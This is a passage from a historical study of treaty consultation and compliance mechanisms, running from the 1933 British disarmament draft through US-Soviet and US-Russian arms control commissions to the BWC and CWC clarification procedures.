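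If B does not ask, any party can request an investigation under Article 73. The Commission must approve the request by two-thirds of all its members, not just those present. With 20 members that means 14 votes, so seven members can stop an investigation by voting against it or staying away. B can vote too, but no great power has a veto, and a government that could block a finding of aggression on its own would need six others to block an inspection. Once the Commission has voted for an investigation, Article 85 obliges the parties to give its delegates the facilities they need and to use the means at their disposal to bring witnesses before them.

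Under Article 74 the Commission sets out the result in a special report. Articles 75 and 76 add periodic investigations, in states that have agreed to them, and a general report at least once a year. Under Article 78 a member who disagrees with a report can have his own opinion included in it. Article 79 requires the Commission to send its reports immediately to the parties and the League Council, and to publish them.

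The parties must then "promptly advise as to the conclusions of the report". "Advise" presumably has its older meaning of taking counsel, which would make this the duty to consult. The duty is minimal, with no deadline beyond "promptly", no rule on where the parties meet or how they vote, and nothing they have to decide. The drafters took much more care over how the Commission establishes the facts than over what governments do with them.

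If two parties cannot settle a dispute about how to interpret or apply the convention, Article 91 lets either of them seek a binding decision from the Permanent Court or from an arbitral tribunal that they choose. The decision could go against B, but the convention would still impose no penalty.

The draft sets out a faster procedure for chemical and bacterial attacks. A state that says it has suffered one notifies the Commission and, at the same time, an authority that the Commission has designated in advance. If there is no such authority, the state notifies the senior foreign diplomat in its capital, so that people already on the spot can begin investigating immediately. The Commission invites the accused state to explain and may send investigators to its territory. It then establishes whether anyone used the weapons, apparently by an ordinary majority of the members present. A victim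 of illegal chemical or incendiary weapons keeps the right to retaliate, under conditions that the parties still had to agree on.

An annex on civil aviation goes further and requires an interim measure before any breach has been established. If a League inspector thinks that a civil aircraft breaks the ban on building such planes for war, the League takes the matter up with the government concerned. That government must then suspend or cancel the aircraft's licence while the investigation continues. Governments could probably accept such a rule because grounding one airliner for a few weeks costs little and is easy to reverse.

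### What changed from the draft of 1930

Most of this machinery came from the conference's Preparatory Commission, which had finished a draft convention in December 1930. The complaints procedure in Article 52 of that draft also runs from a complaint to a published report on which the parties "promptly advise". The British draft changed several parts of this procedure.

| | Preparatory Commission, 1930 | British draft, 1933 |
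|---|---|---|
| Who sits on the commission | Members appointed by selected governments, but not representing them | One representative of each party |
| The accused state | The commission hears it if it wishes | The commission invites it to supply explanations |
| Investigation on its territory | No power to order one | At its own request, or by two-thirds of all members |
| Votes of the states concerned in a complaint | Do not count | Count |

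The Preparatory Commission deliberately kept the new body weak. In its report, which the League of Nations printed with the draft, the Commission described the body as purely consultative and therefore unable to decide what action should follow. Some delegations worried that the body might clash with the courts that would hear disputes about the convention. Others reassured them that the body would not be a tribunal and would only examine matters, report and give opinions.

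The main improvement in the 1933 British draft was that it allowed investigations on the ground. Without them, a commission faced with a denial could do little except compare the accused state's figures with information from other responsible sources. But the commission in the British draft was less independent, because its members represented their governments and could vote on complaints against those governments.

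### Suspending the limits

Both drafts also let a party set its obligations aside. Under Article 88 of the British draft, a state may temporarily suspend provisions of the convention if it is at war or believes that a change of circumstances threatens its national security. It cannot suspend the ban on bombing from the air, the rules on chemical and bacterial weapons, or certain rules taken from the London naval treaty. It must immediately notify the other parties and the Commission. If it cites a change of circumstances, it must also give them a full explanation at the same time, and the other parties must promptly advise on the situation. When the reason for the suspension no longer applies, the state must reduce its forces to the agreed level.

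The Preparatory Commission had explained that it did not require permission first because a threat might be so urgent that a state had to take precautions at once. It regretted this, and relied on notification, explanation, the advice of the other parties and compulsory arbitration to prevent abuse. Its version of the article, which grew out of an American proposal, covered only a change of circumstances. The British draft added war as a separate ground, and required a state at war to notify the other parties but not to explain.

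In the example above, A would not have to wait for the Commission's report on B's 40 extra aircraft. If A considered them a threat to its security, it could suspend its own limit the same day, on suspicion alone, whereas the Vienna Convention would later require three months' notice. B could use the same article by claiming that some earlier change of circumstances had forced it to build the aircraft, but it would then have to explain why it had not notified anyone.

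The two duties to explain are also oddly unequal. A state that openly suspends its limits must give a full explanation, but the Commission only "invites" an accused state to explain. A government planning to exceed its limits would therefore have to explain more if it announced this than if it hid it, at least until someone complained.

### The American declaration of May 1933

The voting rule in Article 4 depended on the United States, which did not intend to sign the article. According to the summaries in the State Department's *List of Papers*, President Roosevelt told the British prime minister, Ramsay MacDonald, on 23 April that he would prefer a declaration to the kind of treaty proposed in Articles 4 and 5. Two days later Washington told its delegation that the United States could not sign the security part. It was willing to make a statement if the conference achieved substantial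 disarmament. By 5 May the State Department was suggesting that the security part be separate within the convention, so that the United States could leave it unsigned and attach its own declaration.

Norman Davis, who led the American delegation, announced the policy on 22 May. In *Address Delivered by the Honorable Norman H. Davis* (1933), he made two offers, both on condition that a general agreement brought a real reduction in armaments. The United States would consult other states if peace was threatened. If those states met, found that a state had broken the peace and took measures against it, the United States would do nothing to defeat their effort, provided it agreed with them about who was guilty.

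The second offer concerned neutral trade. If the other powers blockaded an aggressor, a traditional neutral would have insisted that its citizens could go on trading with both sides, and its navy might have protected their ships. The next day Davis read a tentative text to the British, French, German and Italian delegates, but he handed out no copies because he wanted to stay free to change the wording. He reported in a telegram, *The Chairman of the American Delegation (Davis) to the Secretary of State*, that the text explicitly committed the United States to also withhold protection from any of its citizens whose activities tended to undermine the collective effort.

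The promise to consult was also cautious. In the tentative text, the United States would be "prepared to confer" if someone else arranged a consultation, but it did not undertake to call one. The United States planned to settle the final wording before anyone signed the convention and to attach the declaration to its ratification, which would have given the declaration more weight than a speech. The new administration was offering roughly the kind of unilateral statement Stimson had preferred in 1932.

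### Simon's revised formula

Britain's foreign secretary, Sir John Simon, had to rewrite the security part. If the United States did not sign it, Article 4 would require the agreement of a government that had no duty to attend. According to Davis's telegram, Simon said privately that it might be better to drop Articles 1 to 5 and rely on the League's existing machinery.

On 24 May he presented a new version, which a news agency summarised in the Wanganui Chronicle's *Another Formula* (1933). After a breach or threatened breach of the Pact, the League Council, the Assembly, or any party to the convention outside the League could propose an immediate consultation. If a breach was threatened, the participants would exchange views on how to preserve peace. If one had occurred, they would first use their good offices to restore peace, and would determine who was responsible only if that failed.

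The convening rule was simpler than in March. A state outside the League no longer needed four others to call a meeting, and a League member would go through the Council or the Assembly. The larger change was to put mediation before deciding who was responsible. This order has some merit, since a government that expects the meeting to condemn it has little reason to cooperate. But an attacker could also use the mediation to delay a decision while its army advanced, and the summary gives no deadline for turning to responsibility.

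The French delegate, Joseph Paul-Boncour, welcomed the formula as a great step towards peace. The German delegate was willing to accept the British plan but wanted Germany's right to equality written into the text. The *Telegraph*'s correspondent in Geneva, also quoted in the *Wanganui Chronicle*, thought the new version covered more than the old without adding to Britain's military obligations. He contrasted it with the Geneva Protocol, which in his view had committed Britain to decisive action.

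The Taranaki Daily News' *New American Attitude* (1933) reports the House of Commons debate of 26 May, in which Simon described the American declaration as a fundamental change in the country's attitude to neutrality. He warned that nobody should exaggerate the declaration "by one hair's breadth", because the United States insisted on its independent judgement in every dispute. He also explained that constitutional difficulties had ruled out any other form. The Labour leader, George Lansbury, doubted that a new convention would do much good when states such as Japan were not observing the old ones.

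The same newspaper reported that senators had forced a change in a bill on arms embargoes, so that the president could impose one only on both sides of a war. Many senators thought this had "qualified if not nullified" what Davis had said in Geneva. That seems too strong, because Davis had promised not to obstruct other countries' measures but had not promised an American embargo, and his government could still have declined to protect ships trading with the aggressor. But under the amendment, the United States could not stop selling arms to an aggressor without also stopping sales to the victim.

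### The French demand for means of pressure

France wanted more than consultation, and at the beginning of June its delegation proposed that the signatories commit to using "necessary means and pressure" to make sure everyone carried out the treaty. It also wanted automatic and continuous supervision of armaments.

The Taranaki Daily News' *Exclusion of America* (1933) reported that Davis accepted the supervision but not the pressure. He said the conference had to find a way to exempt the United States from any implied obligation of that kind. American sources said afterwards that their government would consult the other powers about a violation but would not "underwrite the honesty of any nation".

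Stimson had feared that France would mistake an agreement to consult for a promise of help. The French amendment suggests that by June 1933 France understood the difference, since it had already welcomed the consultation clause and was asking for something more. The Americans were willing to let inspectors establish that a state had cheated, but not to commit themselves in advance to doing anything about it.

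### How the conference failed

On 8 June 1933 the conference accepted the British draft as the basis for a future convention, with Germany's agreement, but the draft got no further. Private negotiations continued through the summer. Germany withdrew in October, and the conference went into recess on the 16th.

The talks that followed also failed. Davis addressed the conference again on 29 May 1934. In *Statement by the Honorable Norman H. Davis* (1934), he said that some powers were now talking about limiting armaments instead of reducing them, and others about increasing them. He asked the delegates to return to the position of the previous June. The United States would still join a general non-aggression pact and confer on problems arising from treaties to which it was a party, but it would not take part in European political settlements or promise to use its forces anywhere. The minutes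 of the General Commission, the conference's main committee, end on 11 June 1934 and those of its steering committee on 20 November, according to the League of Nations' *Conference Documents, Volume III* (1936).

The duty to consult does not seem to have caused the failure. The main quarrels were over how far Germany could rearm and how quickly others would disarm. The delegates came closer to agreeing on consultation than on either of these, probably because it required so little of them. But it did not solve the French problem, because a state that gives up weapons takes the risk immediately, and an assurance that others will meet if something goes wrong gives it little protection against a neighbour that keeps its weapons. The American offer was also tied to disarmament, so with no convention to ratify, the United States made no declaration.

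### Two treaties in the Americas

Governments in the Americas did sign treaties on the subject. The first, in 1933, is usually called the Saavedra Lamas treaty after the Argentine foreign minister who drafted it. Its parties condemned wars of aggression and agreed not to recognise territory that a state had taken by force. If one of them broke the treaty, the others were to adopt a common attitude as neutrals and use the political, legal and economic means that international law allowed, but they could not intervene diplomatically or militarily. The treaty sets up a conciliation procedure for disputes but, like the Pact of Paris, does not provide for a meeting at which the other parties would work out their response to a breach.

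Under the Buenos Aires convention of 1936, the American republics must consult each other if something threatens their peace, and must do so without delay if two of them go to war. They must also consult if a war elsewhere endangers the Americas, but they then decide freely whether to cooperate in any action. The convention does not list named powers, provide for a vote on who is responsible, or impose sanctions.

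The United States had offered Europe only a unilateral declaration in 1933, but it signed and ratified this convention. It could do so fairly safely because the convention obliged it to consult and did not let a majority name an aggressor. Nobody could later claim that the consultations had committed it to act against one.

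## Standing commissions between Washington and Moscow

The Permanent Disarmament Commission in the British draft of 1933 never met, because the convention never came into force. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to set up the Standing Consultative Commission, which did meet. It dealt with suspected breaches of two agreements they had signed that May, after the first Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I). The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty restricted defences against long-range missiles, so that each country stayed exposed to the other's retaliation. The Interim Agreement froze the number of launchers for these missiles.

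### How the 1972 commission worked

Article XIII of the ABM Treaty gave the commission a wide mandate. According to the text in the Federation of American Scientists' *Treaty on the Limitation of Anti-Ballistic Missile Systems*, the parties would use it to:

- consider questions about compliance and "related situations which may be considered ambiguous";
- provide, voluntarily, the information that each thought necessary to give confidence in its compliance;
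- consider unintended interference with the satellites and other remote sensors that each used to watch the other;
- agree on how and when to dismantle surplus defences;
- discuss changes in the strategic situation, amendments and further limits on arms.

The reference to ambiguous situations let a government ask about a strange building without first alleging a breach. But the other government decided for itself what information to provide.

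The working rules are in a memorandum of December 1972 and regulations of May 1973, both reprinted in the Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *Briefing on SALT I Compliance* (1979). Each government appointed a commissioner and a deputy. They had to meet at least twice a year, normally in Geneva, and either commissioner could call an extra session, which had to begin as soon as possible after reasonable notice. This rule was much simpler than the British draft's rule for calling conferences, because neither side needed anyone else's support. When possible, the commissioners were to tell each other in advance what they meant to raise. They could also exchange messages between sessions.

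The rules had no voting procedure, so the commission could act only when both sides agreed. They gave it no power to declare a breach, and the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation (2017) notes that it could not impose sanctions. A party that was still dissatisfied could withdraw from the ABM Treaty on six months' notice if it decided that extraordinary events had jeopardised its supreme interests.

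In Washington, the intelligence agencies reported what they had seen, a working group from several departments weighed it, and the president, not the commissioner, decided which suspicions to raise.

The commissioners spent little time on accusations. Robert Buchheim, the American commissioner in 1979, told the senators that the commission spent the overwhelming bulk of its time carrying out the agreements. In 1974, for example, it finished detailed procedures for dismantling missile launchers. These gave both sides a precise standard, which the Soviet Union soon failed to meet.

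### Silo covers and late dismantling

The commissioners first discussed compliance early in 1975, in a special session the United States requested. By mid-1979 the Americans had raised eight issues and the Soviets six, according to a State Department report printed with the hearing.

Sidney Graybeal, a former American commissioner, considered the most serious Soviet complaint to be the one about shelters over Minuteman missile silos. The United States had used small shelters there since 1962 to protect construction work from the weather. In 1973 it began using prefabricated ones of about 2,700 square feet, with four to 12 in place at any time. The Interim Agreement banned deliberate concealment that impeded verification, and satellites could not see through the shelters' roofs. The United States replied that the shelters were only for protection against the weather.

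Early in 1977, after both sides had confirmed that neither should use shelters that impeded verification, the United States cut the size of its shelters by almost half. The Soviets said this was not enough. They raised the issue again in November 1978, in the negotiations on a second treaty, SALT II, because the shelters made it harder to tell single-warhead Minutemen from those with several warheads. In May 1979 the United States stopped using the shelters, as the Soviets had wanted for about four years, but it never admitted a breach.

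The Soviet Union could have more than 740 missile launchers on submarines only if it scrapped older launchers in exchange. Under the commission's procedures, it had to finish scrapping them within four months of the day the submarine carrying their replacements left port for sea trials. Early in 1976 it missed the deadline for 41 of the 51 launchers it was due to dismantle. The Soviets acknowledged the delay before the Americans raised it. They promised to finish by 1 June and accepted an American demand that no more submarines with replacement launchers begin sea trials until then.

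The State Department report says the Soviets kept both promises. The columnist Jack Anderson disputed this in the *Washington Post* in September 1979, writing that American intelligence had found the launchers still not scrapped in June and that the Soviets did not finish until October. The officials at the hearing rejected his claim that the Soviets had exceeded their limit on working launchers. In the declassified transcript, which has many deletions, they do not clearly respond to his claims about the June and October dates.

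Three other cases show how differently a question could end:

- In 1973 American intelligence saw new silos that would have broken the freeze if they were for missiles. The Soviets said they were control posts. The United States closed the matter in 1977, after its own intelligence had come to support that explanation.
- In 1973 and 1974 the radar of a Soviet anti-aircraft system, the SA-5, seemed to be tracking ballistic missiles in flight, which could have been a forbidden test. The Soviets denied testing it for missile defence and argued that the treaty did not limit radars used for safety on a test range. The United States had itself announced such an exemption in 1972. Shortly afterwards the tracking stopped.
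- The Soviet SS-19 missile was much larger than the "light" missiles it replaced. The United States had declared in 1972 that it would treat such a missile as heavy, but the Soviets had never agreed to this. After some discussion in the commission, the two governments moved the question to the SALT II talks, where they settled on a dividing line that left the SS-19 on the light side.

Buchheim claimed that in every case the Soviet practice had stopped or new information had allayed American concern. His claim fits the control posts and the radar but not the SS-19, because the Soviets kept that missile and the United States gave up its own definition.

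The Soviets also wanted the accusations to balance. Buchheim said that if Soviet activities drew too much attention, the Soviets would find something for the Americans to defend. Graybeal thought this was partly why they asked about 177 old Atlas and Titan launchers, which the United States had deactivated by the end of 1966. The Americans provided details and photographed some of the sites, but the Soviets would not drop the subject until SALT II excluded these launchers. Such questions took time, but they probably also made it easier for each side to answer the other, since neither appeared to be the only one accused.

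### Whether privacy hid violations

Under paragraph 8 of the regulations, the commission met in private and could publish its proceedings only if both commissioners agreed. Graybeal said the negotiators had made clear that this rule did not give a commissioner a veto over his government, which could still publish if it thought doing so was in its interest.

Both American commissioners defended keeping the exchanges private. Buchheim said they were unusually candid, and that Soviet officials would tolerate even the word "cheating" in a closed room but not in public. Graybeal argued that privacy let the two sides clear up an ambiguous situation before outsiders concluded that the agreements were collapsing. He also wanted to keep the Soviets unsure of how much American intelligence could detect.

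A false alarm in 1975 supports their case. Press reports alleged that the Soviets had blinded American satellites, perhaps with lasers. Government analysts concluded that the satellites had seen large fires along broken gas pipelines. If Washington had made the accusation officially and publicly, it would have had to retract it.

Critics charged that the commission's privacy protected cheats. Melvin Laird, a former defence secretary, wrote in *Reader's Digest* that the Soviet Union had flagrantly and repeatedly violated its treaties. Graybeal replied that Laird had stretched the facts, and that he knew of no violation of the SALT I agreements. Yet he called the late dismantling a clear violation of the commission's procedures, which he said were legally binding. Senator Edmund Muskie asked whether that was at least a technical breach of the agreement. The witness from the Central Intelligence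 Agency left the question to lawyers. The dispute was therefore partly about how to classify a breach that both sides knew had happened.

Senator John Glenn worried instead that an administration that had spent months persuading the public to support a treaty would be reluctant to accuse the other side soon afterwards. Graybeal disagreed, because he thought an unanswered suspicion would grow and undermine the agreement. Both could be right, since a government has good long-term reasons to raise a breach early but a strong short-term reason to wait until after the ratification vote or the next election.

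Congress could check this only in part. Buchheim told the Senate Foreign Relations Committee that six committees received a record of any understanding the commission reached. They did not receive the minutes of the working group that prepared decisions on what to raise. One of the six, the Senate's intelligence committee, saw intelligence relevant to compliance. But if the president decided not to raise a suspicion, most legislators would have had no way of knowing.

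Muskie pointed out that the public hears specific charges but only general reassurances in reply. The administration had tried to address this by releasing a paper on compliance in February 1978, and the Soviets objected the next month. The 1979 report described every issue that either side had raised and its outcome. By then, the Soviets had not made another formal complaint, and both sides were still using the commission. Graybeal similarly recommended keeping discussions private while an issue is open and reconsidering publication once it is closed. This answers most of the criticism, but it does not address suspicions that a government never raises.

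### The Krasnoyarsk radar

In the early 1980s the United States detected a large radar under construction near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia. Article VI of the ABM Treaty allowed new radars for early warning of a missile attack only along the edge of a country's territory, facing outward. A radar further inland could help guide interceptors and so become part of a nationwide defence. The Krasnoyarsk radar was in the interior and did not face outward.

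The best account of the dispute is *Monitoring, Verification, and Compliance Resolution in US-Russian Arms Control* (2019), by Pavel Podvig and Amy Woolf. Podvig is a researcher at the UN's disarmament institute, and Woolf was then a nuclear policy specialist at the US Congress's research service. They write that the Soviets chose the radar's location for convenience. Their evidence suggests that the radar was unsuitable for guiding interceptors and would have added little to the country's defence. It still breached the treaty, which restricted where such radars could stand, whatever their military value.

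The United States raised the Krasnoyarsk radar in the commission in 1983 and published its accusation in 1984. The Soviets said that the radar tracked objects in space, which the treaty allowed, and proposed a definition of "periphery" that would have covered Krasnoyarsk. They also complained about new American radars in Greenland and Britain. Podvig and Woolf understandably see some technical merit in that complaint, since Article VI refers to the edge of a party's own national territory. The complaint did not help the Soviets, because the United States refused to trade one case against the other.

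In 1987 the Soviets let three members of Congress visit the site. The visitors largely agreed that the radar could not manage a missile defence, but they confirmed that its position and direction conflicted with the treaty and doubted that it was much use for watching space. The Soviet representatives in the commission eventually had to concede that it was poorly suited for this, one of them told Podvig in 2002.

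The commission's main contribution was that it gave both governments the same understanding of what the dispute was about and gradually weakened the Soviet explanation. It did not persuade Moscow to give up the radar.

By then the United States was insisting that the Soviets dismantle the radar, although they had at some point offered to freeze construction or adapt it to another purpose. The U.S. State Department's *Foreign Relations of the United States, 1981–1988, Volume XLIV, Part 1* contains draft instructions for the American delegation to the treaty's third five-year review in 1988. The delegation was to seek Soviet agreement to dismantle the radar and put the American position on record, but not to negotiate the outstanding issues.

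The pressure that worked came from other negotiations. The two countries had signed a treaty on intermediate-range missiles in 1987 and were negotiating START, which would cut their long-range nuclear forces. American officials reportedly warned the Soviets that START would be hard to conclude and get through the Senate while the radar remained. Mikhail Gorbachev, who wanted nuclear disarmament to succeed, wrote to President George H. W. Bush in September 1989 agreeing to dismantle the radar, and the Soviet Union returned to compliance.

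American motives are more open to argument. The public accusation came shortly after President Reagan announced the Strategic Defense Initiative, a plan for a nationwide missile defence that the ABM Treaty would not have allowed. Podvig and Woolf observe that evidence of Soviet violations helped the administration answer critics of this plan. A self-interested motive would not make the accusation false. They also think the demand for complete dismantling may have been too harsh, although they believe American firmness probably helped to save the treaty and get START ratified. That belief is hard to test because nobody knows whether the Senate would have accepted a half-built radar that the Soviets had promised not to finish.

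### What the later commissions changed

Each of the next three treaties in force had its own commission.

| Treaty | Commission | In force | Main ways of checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| ABM Treaty | Standing Consultative Commission | 1972–2002 | Satellites and other remote sensors |
| Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty | Special Verification Commission | 1988–2019 | The same, plus inspections until 2001 |
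| START | Joint Compliance and Inspection Commission | 1994–2009 | The same, plus inspections and data exchanges |
| New START | Bilateral Consultative Commission | 2011–2026 | The same, plus up to 18 inspections a year by each side |

The INF Treaty banned ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. The duty to consult is in the treaty itself. Under Article XIII, quoted in Arms Control Law's *The U.S.-Russian INF Treaty Dispute* (2016), the parties "shall meet" in the commission if either asks. They were to "resolve" questions of compliance, a more ambitious aim than the ABM Treaty's, which was to "consider" them. The INF Treaty did not specify what should happen if they failed.

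New START added a deadline, requiring the commission to convene within 45 days of the session date proposed by either party.

Inspections made more practical difference than the treaties' wording. In the 1970s, a commissioner could check the other side's explanation only against satellite images and other intelligence. Under the later treaties, his government might also have a report from its own inspectors, which it could discuss openly because the other side had been present at the inspection. None of the treaties set up an independent body to judge disputes, and each government still decided for itself whether the other was complying.

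According to Disarmament Diplomacy's *ABM Treaty Demarcation Agreement* (1997), Belarus, Kazakhstan, Russia and Ukraine had taken part in the original commission since 1993 as successors to the Soviet Union. In 1997 the commission held its 55th session and finished negotiating the line between ABM systems and other missile defences. The United States withdrew from the ABM Treaty in 2002.

### A red box on a missile

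The START commission dealt with one problem by agreeing not to treat it as a breach. START prohibited the parties from adding warheads to an existing type of missile. A new type could carry more, but it had to differ substantially from existing types, so that a party could not rename an old missile to evade the limit.

In the 2000s Russia was replacing old missiles that carried several warheads each with the Topol-M, which carried one. To keep its warhead total from falling too far, it put several warheads on the Topol-M, tested the result in 2007 and declared it a new type, the RS-24. Podvig and Woolf say that this would normally have been a violation, and arguably a militarily significant one, since it let Russia deploy hundreds more warheads than it otherwise could have.

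The treaty also required differences that inspectors could see and that related to how the missile worked, but there were none. In December 2007 the commission agreed that Russia would mark the RS-24's launcher with paint or something similar and attach a removable red section to the front of the missile's container.

The United States had apparently decided not to make an issue of it. The commission's job was to agree on wording and paint that would let both governments say the missile complied. The arrangement had some practical value because inspectors could tell the two missiles apart. But the case also gives some support to critics of private commissions. Two governments that want to avoid a quarrel can interpret a limit so loosely that it restricts little, and others who relied on it have no say.

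### The missile that ended the INF Treaty

The United States raised its suspicions about a Russian cruise missile in diplomatic meetings in 2013. In 2014 it publicly accused Russia of violating the INF Treaty, and President Obama wrote to President Putin proposing talks. In autumn 2016 the United States called for a meeting of the treaty's commission. The commission held its first formal meeting on the matter late that year, about three years after the United States first raised its suspicions.

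The dispute concerned two sets of tests. The treaty let the parties test a missile over longer distances from a fixed launcher if they intended it for ships or aircraft, but they could not then put the same missile on a mobile launcher on land. The United States believed that Russia had done this with the 9M729 missile, first testing it beyond 500 kilometres from a fixed launcher and later over shorter distances from a truck. Russia apparently replied that the missile in the long-range tests was a different one.

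If the missiles were identical, Russia had broken the treaty. Podvig and Woolf say that the United States by all indications had convincing evidence of this. It shared the evidence with some of its NATO allies but did not release it to Russia or the public. It did not publicly name the missile until late 2017, and it explained the violation a year later.

American officials said they had given Russia more than enough information to identify the missile. Podvig and Woolf agree that Russia almost certainly knew which one they meant, but argue that the slow, opaque process and the long discussion outside the commission made a settlement harder. Both claims can be true, because Russia could know which missile was in question and still be unable to rebut evidence it had not seen. But Article XIII let either party call a meeting of the commission, so Russia could have asked for one in 2014 and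 demanded the details there.

The treaty provided the commission with little help. Its inspections had ended in 2001, its definition of a cruise missile's range was vague, and its negotiators had designed its checks to verify the destruction of 1980s missiles, not to measure new ones. Russia also made counter-accusations, some of which it had first raised around 2000. The main one was that America's land-based missile defence launchers were of a kind used on ships to fire cruise missiles.

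Outside the commission, the United States publicly accused Russia of a violation, raised the matter in a letter between presidents, and sought its allies' support. The Obama administration apparently wanted Russia to admit the violation before the two sides discussed how to correct it. This left Russia little reason to cooperate, especially as it had already expressed doubts about the treaty. The Trump administration was also sceptical of the treaty. In December 2018 the United States declared Russia in material breach. It gave six months' notice of withdrawal on 2 February 2019, and the treaty ended on 2 August.

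### New START and the refusal to meet

The New START dispute was partly about consultation itself. The two countries had agreed in March 2020 to suspend inspections because of the pandemic. *The United States Accuses Russia of Not Complying with New START Treaty* (2023), in the American Journal of International Law, describes what happened next.

On 8 August 2022 the United States announced that it intended to carry out an inspection. Russia responded by exempting all its facilities, citing a clause that permitted temporary exemptions. It said visa and travel restrictions prevented its own inspectors from reaching the United States. The United States answered that Russian inspectors were free to come, and that the clause applied only to particular conditions at particular sites.

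The commission would have been an obvious place to discuss this, and it had a session scheduled for November. Four days before the session, Russia postponed it, citing the very bad state of relations with the United States, and later refused to set a new date. By then Russia had invaded Ukraine, and the United States was supporting Ukraine's defence.

In January 2023 the State Department reported to Congress that Russia was not complying with the treaty because it had refused inspections and had not convened the commission in time. Lawyers could argue about what counts as a temporary exemption from inspections, but the second charge was easy to establish because the meeting had not taken place within the required 45 days. The State Department found nothing in the treaty that excused missing it for the reasons Russia gave.

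On 21 February Putin announced that Russia was suspending its participation. The foreign ministry gave several legal grounds, including a material breach by the United States and a fundamental change of circumstances, by which it meant American hostility. It said Russia would still keep to the numerical limits and announce missile launches. The United States called the suspension legally invalid and therefore regarded every notification Russia failed to send as a further breach.

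Russia was withholding the data on its forces that each side owed the other twice a year, so in March the United States withheld its own as a countermeasure. American officials described the step as proportionate and reversible. The United States kept sending Russia other notifications and said it was ready to talk about strategic arms at any time. Russia had still not returned to the commission by the spring of 2023.

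The main damage was that each side knew less about the other's forces. In September 2022 Russia had declared 1,549 deployed warheads, one below the limit of 1,550. Without inspections or new data, the United States had to rely on its own intelligence to judge whether Russia was keeping its promise. The treaty expired on 5 February 2026. The parties had already extended it in 2021 by five years, the most it allowed.

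Until the breakdown, the treaty's procedures had worked on a large scale. By February 2023 the parties had held 19 commission meetings, conducted 328 inspections and exchanged more than 25,000 notifications. The duty to consult could not keep these procedures going once Russia decided that its wider conflict with the United States mattered more. But the clause did provide an early and unambiguous sign of that decision, three months before Putin announced the suspension.

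### Politics and technique

Podvig and Woolf conclude that settling these disputes depends mainly on whether the parties are committed to arms control as a way of dealing with their security problems. In their view, a forum for technical discussion, clear treaty terms and good verification help by giving political leaders more options.

The Krasnoyarsk case is the best evidence for this. The radar's location was as clear in 1983 as it was in 1989, yet the Soviet Union denied the breach for most of that time. The commission and the congressional visit weakened its denials, but the larger change was a new leader who wanted START and had reason to think the radar could prevent the treaty.

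Military importance explains the results much less well. Washington disputed a radar for six years although it was of little use to a missile defence. It also let Russia deploy hundreds of extra warheads in return for a painted box.

There are two reasons for caution. Podvig and Woolf describe their three cases as illustrative, and all three involve American concerns about Soviet or Russian weapons. The cases also differ in both politics and how easily the facts could be checked. A satellite can photograph a radar, and visitors can check which way it faces. In the INF dispute, the crucial question was whether two missiles in separate tests were identical, and the evidence was secret. That dispute might have gone better between the same two governments if inspectors had still had access to the factories, or if the United States had found a way to show some of what it knew.

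Commitment is also easy to infer from the outcome, and if it is judged only by whether the parties reached a settlement, no case can disprove the theory. The large cases do offer some independent evidence. Gorbachev was pursuing several disarmament agreements at once, Russia had complained about the INF Treaty before the missile dispute, and in 2022 Russia openly cited the state of relations as its reason for not meeting.

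The smaller disputes of the 1970s fit the conclusion less well. Both governments wanted SALT to continue, but the Americans still did not know what the new Soviet silos were for, and they closed the question only when their intelligence supported the Soviet explanation. Political will brought the two sides together and kept them talking for years, but they also needed facts that both could accept to resolve many of the questions they discussed.

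## Clarification requests and special meetings in multilateral weapons treaties

The commissions between Washington and Moscow could settle a question only if both governments agreed, and there was usually no third party to turn to if they disagreed. Treaties with many parties have more options, because the other parties can vote on an accusation and a permanent technical staff can examine the evidence. The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) of 1972, the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 and the *Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* (1996), which has not entered into force, use these options to very different degrees.

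### Biological weapons: a meeting, then the Security Council

Article V of the BWC requires the parties to consult one another and cooperate in solving any problem over the convention's aims or application. In *Enforcing the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty*, Chalmers and Wingo (2024) of VERTIC, a London organisation that studies how to verify agreements, compare this duty with those in the other two treaties. They point out that Article V covers almost any activity connected with the convention, whether or not anyone suspects a breach.

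The article sets no deadline and no rule for convening a meeting. The parties added both later, at the convention's review conferences. In 1986 they agreed that a consultative meeting should convene promptly on request and could call on technical experts. In 1991 they agreed that it should convene within 60 days of the request, and that they would make every effort to reach consensus on matters of substance before voting. Sweden had asked in 1980 for a council of experts to assess the evidence, but the parties agreed only to meetings.

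The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) has no inspectors. A small office collects voluntary reports on laboratories and past weapons programmes but has no authority to judge them. The Arms Control Association's *Strengthening the BWC* said in the 1990s that the lack of monitoring had reduced the treaty to a gentleman's agreement. Tóth (1997), in *A Window of Opportunity for the BWC Ad Hoc Group*, called a verification regime the "missing link" in the controls on weapons of mass destruction. He was then chairing talks on such a regime, but the negotiations later failed.

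A party that believes another has broken the convention can also complain to the UN Security Council under Article VI, and the Council may investigate. Each of the five permanent members can use its veto to protect itself or an ally, so one specialist quoted by Chalmers and Wingo considers this route "effectively inoperative".

### Chemical weapons: an answer within ten days

The Chemical Weapons Convention's *Article IX* is much more specific, and some drafts of AI agreements have copied it. Suppose state A suspects state B of hiding a stockpile. A can proceed as follows:

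1. A sends B a clarification request. B must reply within 10 days with enough information to answer the doubt, and must explain how the information resolves it.
2. A can instead send the request through the Executive Council, a body of 41 elected parties. The Council forwards it within 24 hours, B again has 10 days, and the Council passes the reply to A within another 24 hours.
3. If A finds the reply inadequate, it can ask the Council to obtain more. The Council may then have the Director-General, who heads the technical staff, set up a group of experts to examine all the available information and report on the facts.
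4. If A is still not satisfied, it can request a special session of the Council, which may recommend any measure it thinks appropriate.
5. If 60 days pass without a solution, or A thinks the matter is urgent, it can request a special session of the Conference, in which every party has a seat. One third of the parties must support this request, which means 65 of the current 193.

A should therefore receive a first answer through the Council within about 12 days. The second round has no deadline, but the 60-day rule prevents B from delaying indefinitely. Once A has enough support, the Conference must meet within 30 days. If A acts as soon as it can, the meeting will take place within about three months of the original request.

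A bare denial from B would not satisfy the duty to explain. But the article does not provide for anyone independent to rule on whether B's first answer was sufficient, so A can call it inadequate while B insists it has answered in full.

A can also skip all these steps and request a challenge inspection anywhere in B's territory. The inspection goes ahead unless three quarters of the Council's members (31 of 41) vote within 12 hours to stop it because the request is frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the convention. A and B cannot take part in this vote. After the inspection, the Council reviews the inspectors' report and considers whether a breach occurred.

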